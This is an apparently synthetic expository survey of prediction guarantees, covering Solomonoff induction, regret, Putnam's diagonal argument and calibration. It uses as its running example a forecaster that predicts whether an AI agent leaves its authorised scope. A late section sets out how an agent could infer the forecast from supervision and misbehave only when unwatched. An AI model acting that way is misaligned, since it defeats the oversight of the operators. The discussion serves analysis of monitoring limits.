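# Prediction guarantees for bounded learned predictors in non-stationary environments

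## Sequential prediction and what a guarantee says

Sequential prediction is the problem of forecasting the next item in a growing sequence from the items seen so far. It arises in weather forecasting, trading, data compression, and language models, which generate text one word fragment at a time. The theory goes back to Laplace, who asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for five thousand years. He treated the sunrises as independent trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After k successes in n trials, his rule of succession gives the next trial a (k+1)/(n+2) probability of success. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, remarks that sunrises on different days are obviously not independent, and that forecasters still rely on assumptions of this kind.

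From 1964 on, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor whose total error is finite in every environment that a program can generate, but nobody can run it. Real predictors have limited time, capacity and training, and the things they forecast change, sometimes in response to the forecast. How much of a mathematical guarantee still holds under those conditions depends first of all on the kind of guarantee.

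### A record of zeros and ones

Suppose an AI agent works through a long series of episodes, carrying out a task in each with the tools and permissions its operator has granted. After each episode, a reviewer logs 0 if the agent stayed within its authorised scope and 1 if it did not. Before each episode, a predictor outputs a probability that the next entry will be 1. The agent's behaviour may change at some episode, perhaps after a software update, and the predictor receives no notice of the change. In this example, the agent leaves its scope with probability 1/16 in each of the first 500 episodes and 1/4 in each of the next 500.

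The *environment* is the process that generates the observations, here the two probabilities together with the date of the change. It is *non-stationary* if its rule for generating observations changes over time, as this one does at episode 501. A *predictor* is a rule that uses the observations so far to give a probability for each possible next observation. Ryabko stresses that environments and predictors are mathematically the same kind of object, since both assign probabilities to what may follow any possible past. A guess about the environment can therefore be used directly as a predictor.

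### Measuring the error of a forecast

*Log loss*, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. A predictor that assigns probability 1/16 to a 1 loses 4 bits if a 1 occurs and about 0.09 bits if a 0 occurs. If a predictor assigns probability zero to a code and that code then occurs, the loss is infinite.

*KL divergence* is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. If the predictor keeps forecasting 1/16 after the agent has moved to 1/4, its expected log loss is about 0.26 bits per episode higher than if it forecast 1/4, or about 129 bits higher over the last 500 episodes.

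*Cumulative squared error* is the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared differences between forecast and true probabilities. Here each code contributes (3/16)², for a total of 0.07 per episode and 35 over the 500 episodes. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains that the cumulative squared error is never more than about 0.69 times the cumulative KL divergence in bits, so a bound on the divergence also bounds the squared error.

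Anyone with the log and the forecasts can calculate the total log loss. The other two measures compare the forecast with the true probabilities, which no log contains.

*Regret* is the predictor's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in a stated comparison class, so it can be calculated without knowing the true probabilities. Suppose the class contains every forecaster that gives one fixed probability for all 1,000 episodes. The best of them gives 5/32 and has an expected loss of about 625 bits. A predictor that loses 630 bits then has a regret of only about 5 bits, although a forecaster who knew the environment would have expected to lose 574.

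### Candidates and their weights

A *mixture predictor* averages the forecasts of many candidate environments, weighted by prior and by fit to the data. A candidate's *prior weight* is its weight in this average before any data arrive. Suppose there are two candidates, a careful agent that leaves its scope with probability 1/16 and a careless one that does so with probability 1/4, with prior weights of 7/8 and 1/8. The first forecast is then 8.6%. If the first code is a 1, the careless candidate's weight rises from 1/8 to 4/11, and the next forecast rises to 13%.

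One general method for choosing the weights uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates an object or environment. A log of 1,000 zeros has a very short program, while a log of 1,000 fair coin flips almost always needs a program of about 1,000 bits. The universal prior gives an environment a weight of roughly 2 to the power −K, so each additional bit halves the weight. If an agent changes at one particular episode out of 1,000, its program typically needs about 10 extra bits to specify the episode, which cuts the weight by a factor of about 1,000.

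*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the candidates the predictor considers. The two-candidate mixture above fails it, because neither candidate ever changes and the true environment has zero weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, advise choosing the smallest class that contains the truth, since the weights must sum to one and every superfluous candidate takes weight from the others. Ryabko puts more emphasis on the danger of leaving the truth out. He reports that for some classes a predictor exists whose average regret vanishes, while every Bayesian combination of the class's members has regret that grows in proportion to the length of the run. He advises enlarging the class until it includes the true environment, even if predicting well for every member then becomes impossible.

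### What exactly a bound promises

Suppose a mixture gives the true environment a prior weight of 1/8. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives three kinds of guarantee about the mixture's error. The first is that its expected total KL error over an infinite run is at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits. This is an average over all the runs the environment could produce, but a user gets only one. The second kind bounds the total error of a single run with high probability, but the bound is looser. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds twenty times its average at most one time in twenty) turns the 3 bits into a bound of 60 bits that holds for at least 95% of runs. At a failure rate of one in a million, it gives 3 million bits, while the paper's own bound is about 1,000. The third guarantee is that, with probability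 one, the error at step t tends to zero as t grows. This is the least useful of the three to an operator, because it doesn't specify an episode by which the error will be small.

Lattimore and colleagues also point out that a user cannot compute these errors without knowing the true environment. They use the observations to construct an upper bound on the errors that holds at all steps simultaneously with a chosen probability. The bound depends on the prior weight of the true environment, which the user typically does not know either. If the class is finite, giving every environment equal weight makes this value known, but the class must still contain the true environment.

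Whether a bound is absolute or relative to rivals often depends only on realizability, meaning whether the true process is among the candidates. Ryabko shows that a mixture's expected total log loss exceeds that of any candidate with weight 1/8 by at most 3 bits, whatever process generates the data. If that candidate is the true process, the bound guarantees accuracy in absolute terms. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the mixture does at most 3 bits worse than a candidate that may itself predict badly.

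In *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases*, Ryabko (2010) distinguishes three prediction problems using Markov chains, processes whose next step depends only on a limited part of the recent past. In the first, the forecaster knows that the data come from such a chain. In the second, the forecaster assumes only that some chain predicts the data well. In the third, the forecaster assumes nothing and aims to predict as well as the best chain, however badly that chain does. When forecasts are scored by average KL divergence, each problem is strictly harder than the one before. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) give the limiting case for learning from labelled examples. If the labels are coin flips, the best rule in any class is right half the time, and a learner that matches it fully meets its guarantee.

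A bound can also hold for each environment or only on average over environments. Suppose a prior puts 99% of its weight on agents that never change, where a predictor's total error is 1 bit, and 1% on agents that do change, where it is 200 bits. The average error is about 3 bits, but an operator whose agent changes gets an error of 200 bits. Li and Teng prove both kinds of bound for imperfectly trained predictors and find a large gap between them. An average bound is useful only to the extent that the prior resembles the agents people deploy, which is an empirical question.

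A bound on the total error over a run does not determine when the error occurs. If the bound is 3 bits, the predictor may incur all 3 in one episode, by giving probability 1/8 to a code that was certain to occur. For independent trials with a fixed probability, estimates are typically accurate to order 1/√n after n trials. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) note in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that useful statements about particular time steps are impossible for a predictor meant for all computable environments, because it is so general. They instead bound the error over the remaining future, given what the predictor has already seen.

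Goldberg and colleagues use an intermediate definition, which requires the forecast at a randomly chosen step to be close to the truth with probability 1−δ. With δ at 5% and 1,000 episodes, this allows 50 bad forecasts on average, and all 50 may come directly after the change.

Most of these statements concern only the next observation. Ryabko's 2010 paper also considers a much stronger requirement, that the forecast probabilities of all future events, however distant, converge to the true ones. No single predictor can meet this requirement for every possible bias of a coin.

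### Limits on the predictor

The weakest requirement is that the predictor be computable, meaning that some program produces its forecasts. Even this requirement excludes any method that needs exact values of K, because no program can compute K for every string.

Running time is a harder constraint. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. If the steps grow as the square of the length, an input of 1,000 codes takes about a million steps. Trying every program of up to 1,000 bits would take more than 10³⁰⁰. Goldberg and colleagues therefore work with time-bounded versions of K, which count only programs that finish within a set number of steps. These versions are computable, but computing them may still be infeasible. *One-way functions* are easy to compute but, on typical inputs, infeasible to invert. If they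 exist, as most cryptography assumes, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether a string has a program of a given length that finishes in a given time.

The third limit is finite capacity and training. A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, the optimisation that sets them is imperfect, and the training data are finite. Li and Teng express the shortfall as the KL divergence from the ideal mixture to the trained predictor. This is the *approximation gap*, η. If η is 2 bits, the trained predictor's total loss on sequences drawn from the mixture is on average 2 bits higher than the ideal predictor's. The gap can be infinite if the predictor gives probability zero to an event missing from the training data.

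The limits are separate. A fast and accurate predictor may exist for a class of environments while training fails to find it.

### Kinds of change

Change that follows a fixed rule is the easiest kind to handle. "Probability 1/16 up to episode 500 and 1/4 afterwards" is a single rule, so a mixture can include it among its candidates. Lattimore and colleagues explicitly allow non-stationary environments as long as the class contains them. A mixture that is given the two probabilities and puts equal weight on 1,000 possible dates for the change loses at most about 10 bits in expectation relative to a predictor that is also given the date, compared with the 129 bits lost by ignoring the change.

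Arbitrary change follows no rule that the predictor could have listed in advance. Ryabko's argument shows that, for any predictor, some sequence then gives a log loss of at least 1 bit per episode, or 1,000 bits in all. At each step, this sequence takes the code to which the predictor gave the lower probability. A forecaster who always answers 1/2 does at least as well without looking at the data. Without assumptions about the environment, a guarantee is informative only if it compares the predictor with rivals, and how demanding it is depends heavily on which rivals are chosen. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes earlier work on abrupt changes in which the rival knows when the changes come but not the probabilities between them. That rival is much harder to match than the best fixed forecast.

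Finally, the environment may change in response to the forecast. An operator who reads a forecast of "25%" may withdraw some of the agent's permissions, which then keeps the agent within its scope. An agent with access to the forecast could also behave well whenever the forecast risk is high and badly whenever it is low. An environment that can respond to each forecast can produce the worst-case sequence above every time, whereas under arbitrary change that sequence is only one of very many possibilities.

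### Acting on the next forecast

Whether to act on a learned model's forecast of the next code depends partly on the stakes. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a medical test that puts the chance of cancer at 10%. Treatment is still the better choice because missing a cancer does a hundred times as much harm as needless treatment. Suppose that an out-of-scope episode causes the operator a loss of 1 unit, and that close supervision prevents it but causes a loss of 0.1. The operator should supervise whenever the probability that the next code is a 1 is above 10%.

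Suppose the operator now uses Laplace's rule. After 500 episodes with 31 ones, the forecast is 6.4%, very close to the true 1/16, and the operator rightly lets the agent run alone. At episode 501 the true probability rises to 25%, but the forecast is still 6.4%. With typical outcomes, the forecast takes about 120 more episodes, some 30 of them out of scope, to pass 10%. Even at episode 1,000 it is only about 16%.

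A better predictor would react sooner, but none could have predicted the change at episode 501 from the log alone, because the first 500 codes look the same whether the agent is about to change or never will. Any justification for trusting that forecast has to come from outside the log, either from an assumption about how such agents change or from experience with other agents.

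## Solomonoff's ideal predictor and its error bounds

Solomonoff's predictor rests on a very weak assumption about how agents change: some program generates the log, and shorter programs deserve more weight than longer ones. It is a mixture predictor whose candidates are all the environments that a program can generate. They include random environments, for which the program computes the probabilities. If M is the mixture, ν a candidate and x any finite log, then

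M(x) = the sum over all candidates ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

The predictor forecasts the next code by comparing M for the log followed by a 1 with M for the log followed by a 0.

Up to a constant factor, the mixture's probability for x equals the probability that a universal computer, one that can run every program, produces output beginning with x when fed coin flips. The flips produce a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains that no procedure can list all and only the programs that compute proper probabilities, so Leonid Levin also allowed candidates whose probabilities add up to less than one.

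### From prior weight to total error

Solomonoff published his central bound in 1978. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, gives a short derivation. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so if μ is the true environment, then for every log x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

Taking logarithms gives log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ). The left side is the mixture's total extra log loss on x compared with a forecaster who knows μ. Its average over sequences generated by μ is the total KL divergence, which is therefore at most K(μ) bits at any sequence length.

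The next step is to divide this total among the episodes. The probability of a log is the product of the probabilities of its codes, each given the codes before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The total KL divergence is therefore the sum of the expected divergences of the single forecasts. Finally, if the true probability of a 1 is y and the forecast is z, then

2(y − z)² ≤ ln 2 · (KL divergence of that forecast in bits).

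The left side is the squared error of the forecast. Adding up all the episodes gives Solomonoff's theorem:

cumulative squared error ≤ ln 2 · K(μ), or about 0.69 K(μ).

Hutter proves the same bound for any finite number of possible codes. Because the sum is finite even for an infinite run, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

The bound also limits how often a forecast can be badly wrong. A forecast that is off by 10 percentage points has a squared error of 0.02. If K(μ) is 30 bits, the total is at most 20.8, which allows up to 1,040 such forecasts on average. That is more than the number of episodes in the 1,000-episode log, so the theorem guarantees little about a log of that length unless the environment is simpler. The bound can't be tightened much, because a counting argument in Hutter shows that for most environments a number of errors proportional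 to K is unavoidable.

### Wrong predictions and their costs

Hutter (2000) points out in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that convergence of the probabilities does not by itself limit the number of wrong predictions. Suppose a forecaster who knows μ errs at step n with probability 1/n², and the mixture errs with probability 1/n. The forecaster's expected total number of errors is less than two, while the mixture's grows without limit. Yet the squared differences between their error probabilities have a finite sum, so Solomonoff's theorem alone doesn't exclude this case.

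Hutter's own bound does. It applies to a predictor that always names the likelier code. If the informed forecaster expects E errors over some number of steps, the mixture expects at most

H + √(4EH + H²)

more, where H is at most ln 2 · K(μ). When E is large, the excess is of order √E. With K(μ) at 30 bits and E at 10,000, the mixture makes at most about 930 additional errors, or 9%. With E at a million, the excess is below 1%.

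Hutter illustrates this with a betting game. A dealer throws one of two dice, the first with four black faces and two white ones, the second with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule that the player doesn't know. Each round costs $3 and a correct guess returns $5. A player who knew the rule would guess right two-thirds of the time and earn 33 cents a round on average. The universal predictor is guaranteed positive expected winnings after about 230 rounds per bit of K(μ), or 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit rule. It uses most of those rounds to separate the dealer's rule from the randomness of the dice.

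Counting wrong predictions is a poor measure when the dangerous event is rare. If the agent leaves its scope with probability 1/16 at first and 1/4 later, 0 is always the more likely code. A predictor that always outputs 0 then makes no more errors than the informed forecaster, but it never signals that the operator should supervise. Hutter therefore extends the bound to decisions with arbitrary losses between 0 and 1. The square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the informed forecaster's by at most √(2 ln 2 · K(μ)).

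Suppose the operator loses 1 unit from an unsupervised violation and 0.1 from supervising an episode, and the log records what the agent attempts even under supervision. Over 1,000 episodes with the change at episode 501, an informed operator expects to lose about 81 units. If K(μ) is 30 bits, the bound for an operator who follows the mixture is 239 units, which is more than the 100 units the operator would lose by supervising every episode. If the run continues to a million episodes, the informed operator expects to lose about 100,000 units, and the bound is only 4% higher.

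### The cost of a change

None of these steps assumes that the environment stays the same. Hutter states that he needs no assumption of independence, limited memory or stationarity. The derivation uses only the weight of μ, so it covers any schedule of changes that a program can generate, such as the dealer's rule for switching dice.

A change therefore raises the bound by the length of its description. A single change at episode n adds K(n) bits, which is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant. The second term encodes where the number ends. At n = 1,000, the two terms total about 17 bits. A rule such as "switch every hundred episodes" adds a fixed number of bits however many switches it produces, but changes that follow no rule must each be described separately. If such changes continue forever, no finite program can specify them all, and K(μ) is infinite.

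Irregular change can also be described as random. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its behaviour after each episode. The probabilities in this environment are easy to compute, so K(μ) is small and the theorem applies. But the informed forecaster in the comparison has only the probability of a change, not its date. The bound ensures that the mixture will do nearly as well as that forecaster, which also can't predict when each change will happen.

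### The first violation

Suppose an agent stays within its scope (code 0) through episode 999 and leaves it (code 1) in every episode from 1,000 onwards. A program for this environment needs little more than the number 1,000, so K(μ) is about 17 bits plus a constant. The log is deterministic, so a forecaster that knows μ makes no errors. Each time the mixture predicts the wrong code, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2 and loses at least one bit. Its total loss is at most K(μ) bits, so it makes at most K(μ) errors, even on an infinite log. Laplace's rule makes about 1,000 errors on the same log, because it predicts 0 until the log contains as many ones as zeros.

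Yet the mixture assigns almost no probability to the first violation. After 999 zeros, most of its weight is on "always 0", which has a very short program. The candidates whose first 1 comes at episode 1,000 must specify that number, so their combined weight is only about 2^(−K(1000)) times that of "always 0". The forecast probability of a violation at episode 1,000 is therefore about 1 in 100,000, ignoring constants. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 1,001, about a hundred times more. Hutter derives bounds of this kind for single forecasts and describes them as weak.

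The forecast is low because the predictor predicts well for agents that never change. If a log consists of zeros forever, the forecast probabilities of a 1 add up to at most 0.69 K(μ) over the whole run. The forecast can therefore exceed the operator's 10% threshold at most about seven times per bit of K(μ), so the predictor can raise the alarm on a few dates but not throughout the run. The universal predictor assigns a slightly higher probability to a 1 at positions whose numbers have short descriptions, such as 1,000, than at most neighbouring positions.

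The bound on total errors therefore barely limits when they occur. If the change comes at episode 1,000,000 instead, the formula for K(n) gives 29 bits rather than 17. The bound allows only 12 more errors, although the predictor has given nearly a million reassuring forecasts before the first violation.

Chernov and colleagues bound future errors by the complexity of μ given the past plus the complexity of the past's length. After 999 zeros, μ has a very short description, "continue to the present length, then switch". But the second term, K(999), is again about 17 bits, so the bound has hardly fallen just before the violation. It falls much further in their own example, in which the same 512-by-512 colour image appears at every step. The ordinary bound allows about 6.3 million errors, one for each bit in the image, while theirs is a small constant once the first image has appeared.

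The value of such a guarantee depends on whether the operator can recover from a violation. Suppose the operator supervises whenever the forecast exceeds 10%. Each unsupervised violation then adds at least 3.3 bits to the predictor's log loss, so if K(μ) is 30 bits, there can be at most nine, however long the deployment runs. If each violation causes a loss of 1 unit, the total is small over a long deployment, but if the first does irreversible damage, limiting the later ones doesn't help.

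### Logs with unpredictable tasks

A realistic log also records the task in each episode. Suppose the agent leaves its scope exactly when the task gives it network access. This rule is simple, but K(μ) now measures the complexity of the whole environment, including the process that generates the tasks, which may have no short description. For example, a program can easily tell black-and-white films from colour films, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*).

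They therefore bound the error only on the entries that the rule determines. If a k-bit program computes the rule within a fixed time limit, the sum of the squared errors on those entries is at most of order k³ (log k)⁴, however complex the tasks are. For computable patterns in general, their bound grows exponentially with k, and they do not know whether a polynomial bound holds.

The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit. For infinitely many N, there is a list of N tasks on which this sum is at least of order log N/(log log N)², even if the correct entry is always 0. So on an unfavourable list of tasks, the universal predictor can keep giving small false alarms about an agent that never leaves its scope. The growth is very slow, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that it does not occur with a variant of the mixture designed for prediction from given inputs.

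### The choice of reference machine

The value of K depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the old machine and the new one. Hutter expects this constant to be of reasonable size for natural machines. The constant hardly matters in a theorem about infinite runs, but an extra 100 bits allows up to 100 more errors in a deterministic environment, which is a lot in a log of 1,000 episodes.

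Unnatural machines are much worse. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large. For example, one could build a machine on which the shortest programs all describe agents that leave their scope at episode 1,000. A predictor using that machine would confidently predict this violation even for agents that never commit it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that for any two universal predictors of this type, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. Such sequences have probability zero in any one computable environment, but the proof does not establish a time by which the forecasts must agree on the other sequences.

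Data alone cannot determine how to predict. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show this by counting the functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs that fit three observations. Exactly one in 19 of these functions gives any particular output at a fourth input, so a forecaster who gives them all equal weight learns nothing about that output from the observations. The same argument applies to experience with other agents, because using earlier prediction problems to decide how to approach the next one is itself a prediction problem.

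Their solution is to favour programs that are short given everything the forecaster already has. The reference machine can read this background information from a second tape, which they call an oracle. A program that uses a large software library then needs only a short reference to it. If the tape holds a deployment plan with a software update scheduled for episode 1,000, specifying the date takes a few bits instead of 17, so the predictor gives a change at that episode a higher probability. The choice of reference machine also matters less, because the tape can hold translators for better machines. The guarantee now depends on what is on the tape, and two operators with different files will have different ideal predictors.

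### Forecasts of the distant future

The bounds so far concern only the next code, but an operator may also want to know whether the agent will ever leave its scope. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the relevant theorem in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it as a result about two observers with different priors who see the same data. If the first observer gives positive probability to every event to which the second does, and the second's probabilities are the true ones, then with probability one their forecasts merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events in the entire future, tends to zero.

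A mixture satisfies the condition for every candidate with positive weight, and Sterkenburg uses the theorem to prove that the mixture's forecasts converge. This is consistent with Ryabko's result that no single predictor can achieve such convergence for every possible bias of a coin. There are uncountably many biases, and Solomonoff's mixture gives positive weight to exactly the countably many that have a program.

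The merging result also doesn't specify when the mixture's probabilities will be close to the true ones. In the running example, ignoring constants, suppose a first violation at episode n has weight 1/(n (log₂ n)²) and "never" has weight 1. After 999 zeros, the mixture assigns a probability of 0.001% to a violation in the next episode and about 6.5% to one at any future time. The true probability is 100% in both cases. Just before episode 1,000, the largest difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is still almost 1, and it falls only once violations occur.

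### If no program generates the environment

Sterkenburg objects that computability is itself an assumption about the world, and a difficult one to assess. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to the computability limits that statisticians face.

Some failures of the assumption do little harm. Suppose the agent leaves its scope with a fixed probability that no program can compute. Over n episodes, an approximation accurate to about 1/√n is enough, and specifying it takes about ½ log₂ n bits. The mixture includes a program that uses this approximation, so its total error after a million episodes is about 10 bits plus the bits needed to describe the rest of the program. Over an infinite run the total error grows without limit, but the average error per episode tends to zero. Hutter also argues that the universal mixture predicts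 better in uncomputable environments than the usual mixtures over continuous parameters.

Only the regret bound holds for an arbitrary environment. On every individual log, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any candidate ν by at most K(ν) bits. Sterkenburg describes this as a move from reliability to optimality, meaning that the mixture has a low loss whenever some computable predictor does. He also notes that the mixture may fail to converge on a sequence even when one of its candidates does. The mixture is not computable, and no computable predictor can fully replace it.

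Ebtekar and colleagues sharpen the regret bound. They compare the universal predictor, which has a tape of background information, with any rival program on any log, even one written by an adversary. Up to a constant, the regret is at most the information about the log that is in the rival's program but not on the tape. They measure that information by how many bits shorter the log's description becomes when the rival's program is available in addition to the tape.

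The length of the rival's program no longer matters. A rival with an endless supply of random bits has an infinitely long program, but it gains almost nothing because the bits contain almost no information about the log. A rival with the date "episode 1,000" in its code can beat the universal predictor by about 17 bits, nearly all at the first violation. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information, even using random numbers. A rival can have the date in advance only by luck or because the information already existed somewhere, for example with a developer who built in the trigger.

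Because the bound is relative, it does not guarantee a warning. If neither the tape nor any rival contains information about the change, the universal predictor has little regret but still fails to predict the first violation. Putting the agent's code on the tape can make the violation predictable, but only because the theorem places no limit on computing time. The ideal predictor can run the code forward to episode 1,000, while an operator with the same code may be unable to work out its behaviour before that episode arrives.

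## Environments that can compute the forecast

The agent may have the forecaster's code and enough time to run it. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a procedure that defeats any computable predictor by using the predictor's own program.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who sought a formal rule for learning from evidence. Putnam required such a rule to be computable and to eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no rule can meet both requirements.

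The proof uses the worst-case sequence from Ryabko's argument, in which each code is the one the predictor gave the lower probability (or a 1 if both codes got 1/2). The predictor loses at least 1 bit per episode on this sequence, so its forecasts never converge to the truth. If the predictor is computable, a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor on the log so far and appending the less likely code each time. The log is therefore computable, and a rival predictor that runs the same program predicts it with no loss.

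Against Laplace's rule, the procedure produces the log 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The rule's forecasts settle near 1/2, and it loses about 1,005 bits over 1,000 episodes even though the log's pattern is obvious.

The defeating environment is also simple. Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the environment's program needs only the predictor's program and a fixed routine that reverses the output, so its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. If the predictor's shortest program has 10,000 bits, Solomonoff's ideal predictor loses little more than 10,000 bits on the whole infinite log. The computable predictor has lost that much by episode 10,000 and keeps losing. This also proves that the ideal predictor is not computable. If it were, it would have a defeating log of its own, on which its loss would exceed its bound.

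Using random numbers inside the predictor doesn't restore its accuracy. Legg notes that the environment can simulate such a predictor, estimate its probabilities to any precision and again choose the less likely code, so the predictor does no better than chance.

### Approximating the ideal predictor

Levin's version of Solomonoff's mixture does not escape this problem, even though its class of candidates contains its own universal member. That is impossible for a class of fully computable predictors. It is possible here because a program can produce estimates of M(x) that rise towards the true value, as it can for every candidate in the mixture. But a forecast is M for the longer log divided by M for the shorter one, and rising estimates of both numbers don't give a rising estimate of the ratio.

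Sterkenburg proves that no program can supply estimates that converge to the forecasts from below. If one could, a second program could use them to write zeros until it found that the forecast of a further 0 exceeded 1/2, then write a single 1 and start again. Each search would end, because a log that continues with zeros forever is computable and the predictor must learn it. The resulting log would be computable, but the predictor would give less than 1/2 to every 1 in it, contrary to Solomonoff's theorem. If 0 means that an agent stays within its scope and 1 means that it leaves, this log describes an agent that stays until the predictor gives more than 1/2 to its staying, leaves once, and repeats.

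A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right forecast, but nothing indicates when they have settled. An operator who needs a forecast before episode 501 has to stop at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, the operator can't follow the method either. Allowing even less computable predictors doesn't help, because the same argument applies at every level. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

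Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff's ideal predictor can guide the design of real ones. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it under some choice of reference machine and time limit, so being an approximation guarantees nothing by itself. He advises developers to ask which kinds of data suit their method's assumptions. His argument is compatible with guarantees over restricted classes of environments, which are the only guarantees a computable predictor can have.

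### Complexity and running time

Even a restricted class can require a complex predictor. Legg shows that some computable predictor eventually stops making errors on every deterministic log that a program of at most n bits can generate. The predictor has a built-in count of the programs up to n bits that never stop producing output. It runs all the programs up to that length in parallel until that many have printed enough entries, then predicts with one whose output matches the log so far. The predictor's length is n bits plus a term of order log n, but no general procedure can find this count.

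A predictor that learns every log of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least n minus a constant, because every predictor fails on some log hardly more complex than itself, and that log's complexity must exceed n. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex logs. For example, "always 0" learns any log that ends in zeros, whatever came before.

Legg also shows that in any consistent formal system, once n passes some threshold, there is no proof that a particular predictor learns the whole class. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs and print the predictor, which would give a complex predictor a short description. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. A proof for a narrower class remains possible.

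These results ignore running time, and with enough time the predictor has the advantage. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every log for which some program can print the first n entries in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n, so it can fail only on logs that are extraordinarily slow to compute. It tries all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which could take more than 10⁶⁰ steps at episode 100.

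If the predictor has a time limit, the environment needs only slightly more time to defeat it. The environment runs the predictor, compares the two probabilities and outputs the less likely code. Legg notes that his results hold under any complexity measure for which reversing one bit adds little complexity, including measures that count time. A predictor that takes a minute per episode therefore loses to an environment that takes slightly longer. A new predictor given two minutes could run that environment and predict it perfectly, but another environment would defeat the new predictor.

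### An agent that learns the forecast

An AI agent can act as the defeating environment if, before acting, it knows which code the forecaster assigns the lower probability, and if its behaviour depends on that knowledge. It doesn't always need the forecaster's source code. If the forecaster uses Laplace's rule, an agent that remembers its own log can compute the forecast itself. The operator's response may also reveal the forecast.

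Suppose the operator uses Laplace's rule and supervises whenever the forecast exceeds 10%. As before, the operator loses 1 unit for each unsupervised violation and 0.1 for each supervised episode. The agent never sees the forecast, but it can tell whether the operator is supervising, and it leaves its scope when, and only when, it is unsupervised. The forecast starts at 50% and falls after each episode without a violation. It reaches 10% at episode 9, so the operator stops supervising and the agent leaves its scope. The forecast then rises to 18%, supervision resumes, and the next violation comes at episode 19. After 1,000 episodes there have been 100 violations and the operator has lost 190 units, compared with the 100 it would have lost by supervising every episode.

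Putnam's diagonal argument proves much less about an agent that can neither compute the forecast nor observe its effects. For each forecaster, there is still a log that would defeat it, but the agent would produce that log, doing the opposite of each forecast, only by coincidence. The agent may still be hard to predict for other reasons, such as a cryptographic computation that the forecaster can't invert. The guarantee therefore depends partly on security, namely who can read or reproduce the forecast and how much the operator's conduct reveals about it.

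### Calibrated forecasts

In the supervision example, every forecast in the second half of the log lies between 10% and 10.2%, and violations occur in 10% of those episodes. This record is excellent by one common standard, calibration. A forecaster is *calibrated* if violations occur in about 10% of the episodes to which it gives a probability of 10%, and likewise for every other probability.

A forecaster without randomness can fail even this standard. Putnam's environment produces a violation after every forecast below 1/2 and none after any forecast above it. Randomised forecasts can avoid this failure. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, credits Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with pioneering online calibration in 1998, and uses its later forms to answer an older question, whether social events can be predicted when the forecast influences them.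 In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can negate itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that there can be forecasts that influence events and still match them on average, but they gave no efficient way to find such forecasts.

Perdomo does. His forecaster needs no knowledge of how outcomes react, and the reaction may jump at a threshold. He measures calibration with a set of tests. Each test c gives a weight to an episode according to its features x and the forecast p, and the average of c(x, p) · (y − p) must be close to zero, where y is the outcome. After n episodes, with probability 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

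regret(n)/n + √((log(number of tests) + log(1/δ))/n).

The regret is the largest total error that the online algorithm allows on any test, and it grows like √n. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.12 after 1,000 episodes and about 0.012 after 100,000, ignoring constants. The first figure is almost two-thirds of the difference between an agent that leaves its scope in 1/16 of episodes and one that does so in 1/4. The online algorithm works even against an opponent that keeps changing its behaviour, but the bound for the finished predictor assumes that the reaction to a given forecast stays the same.

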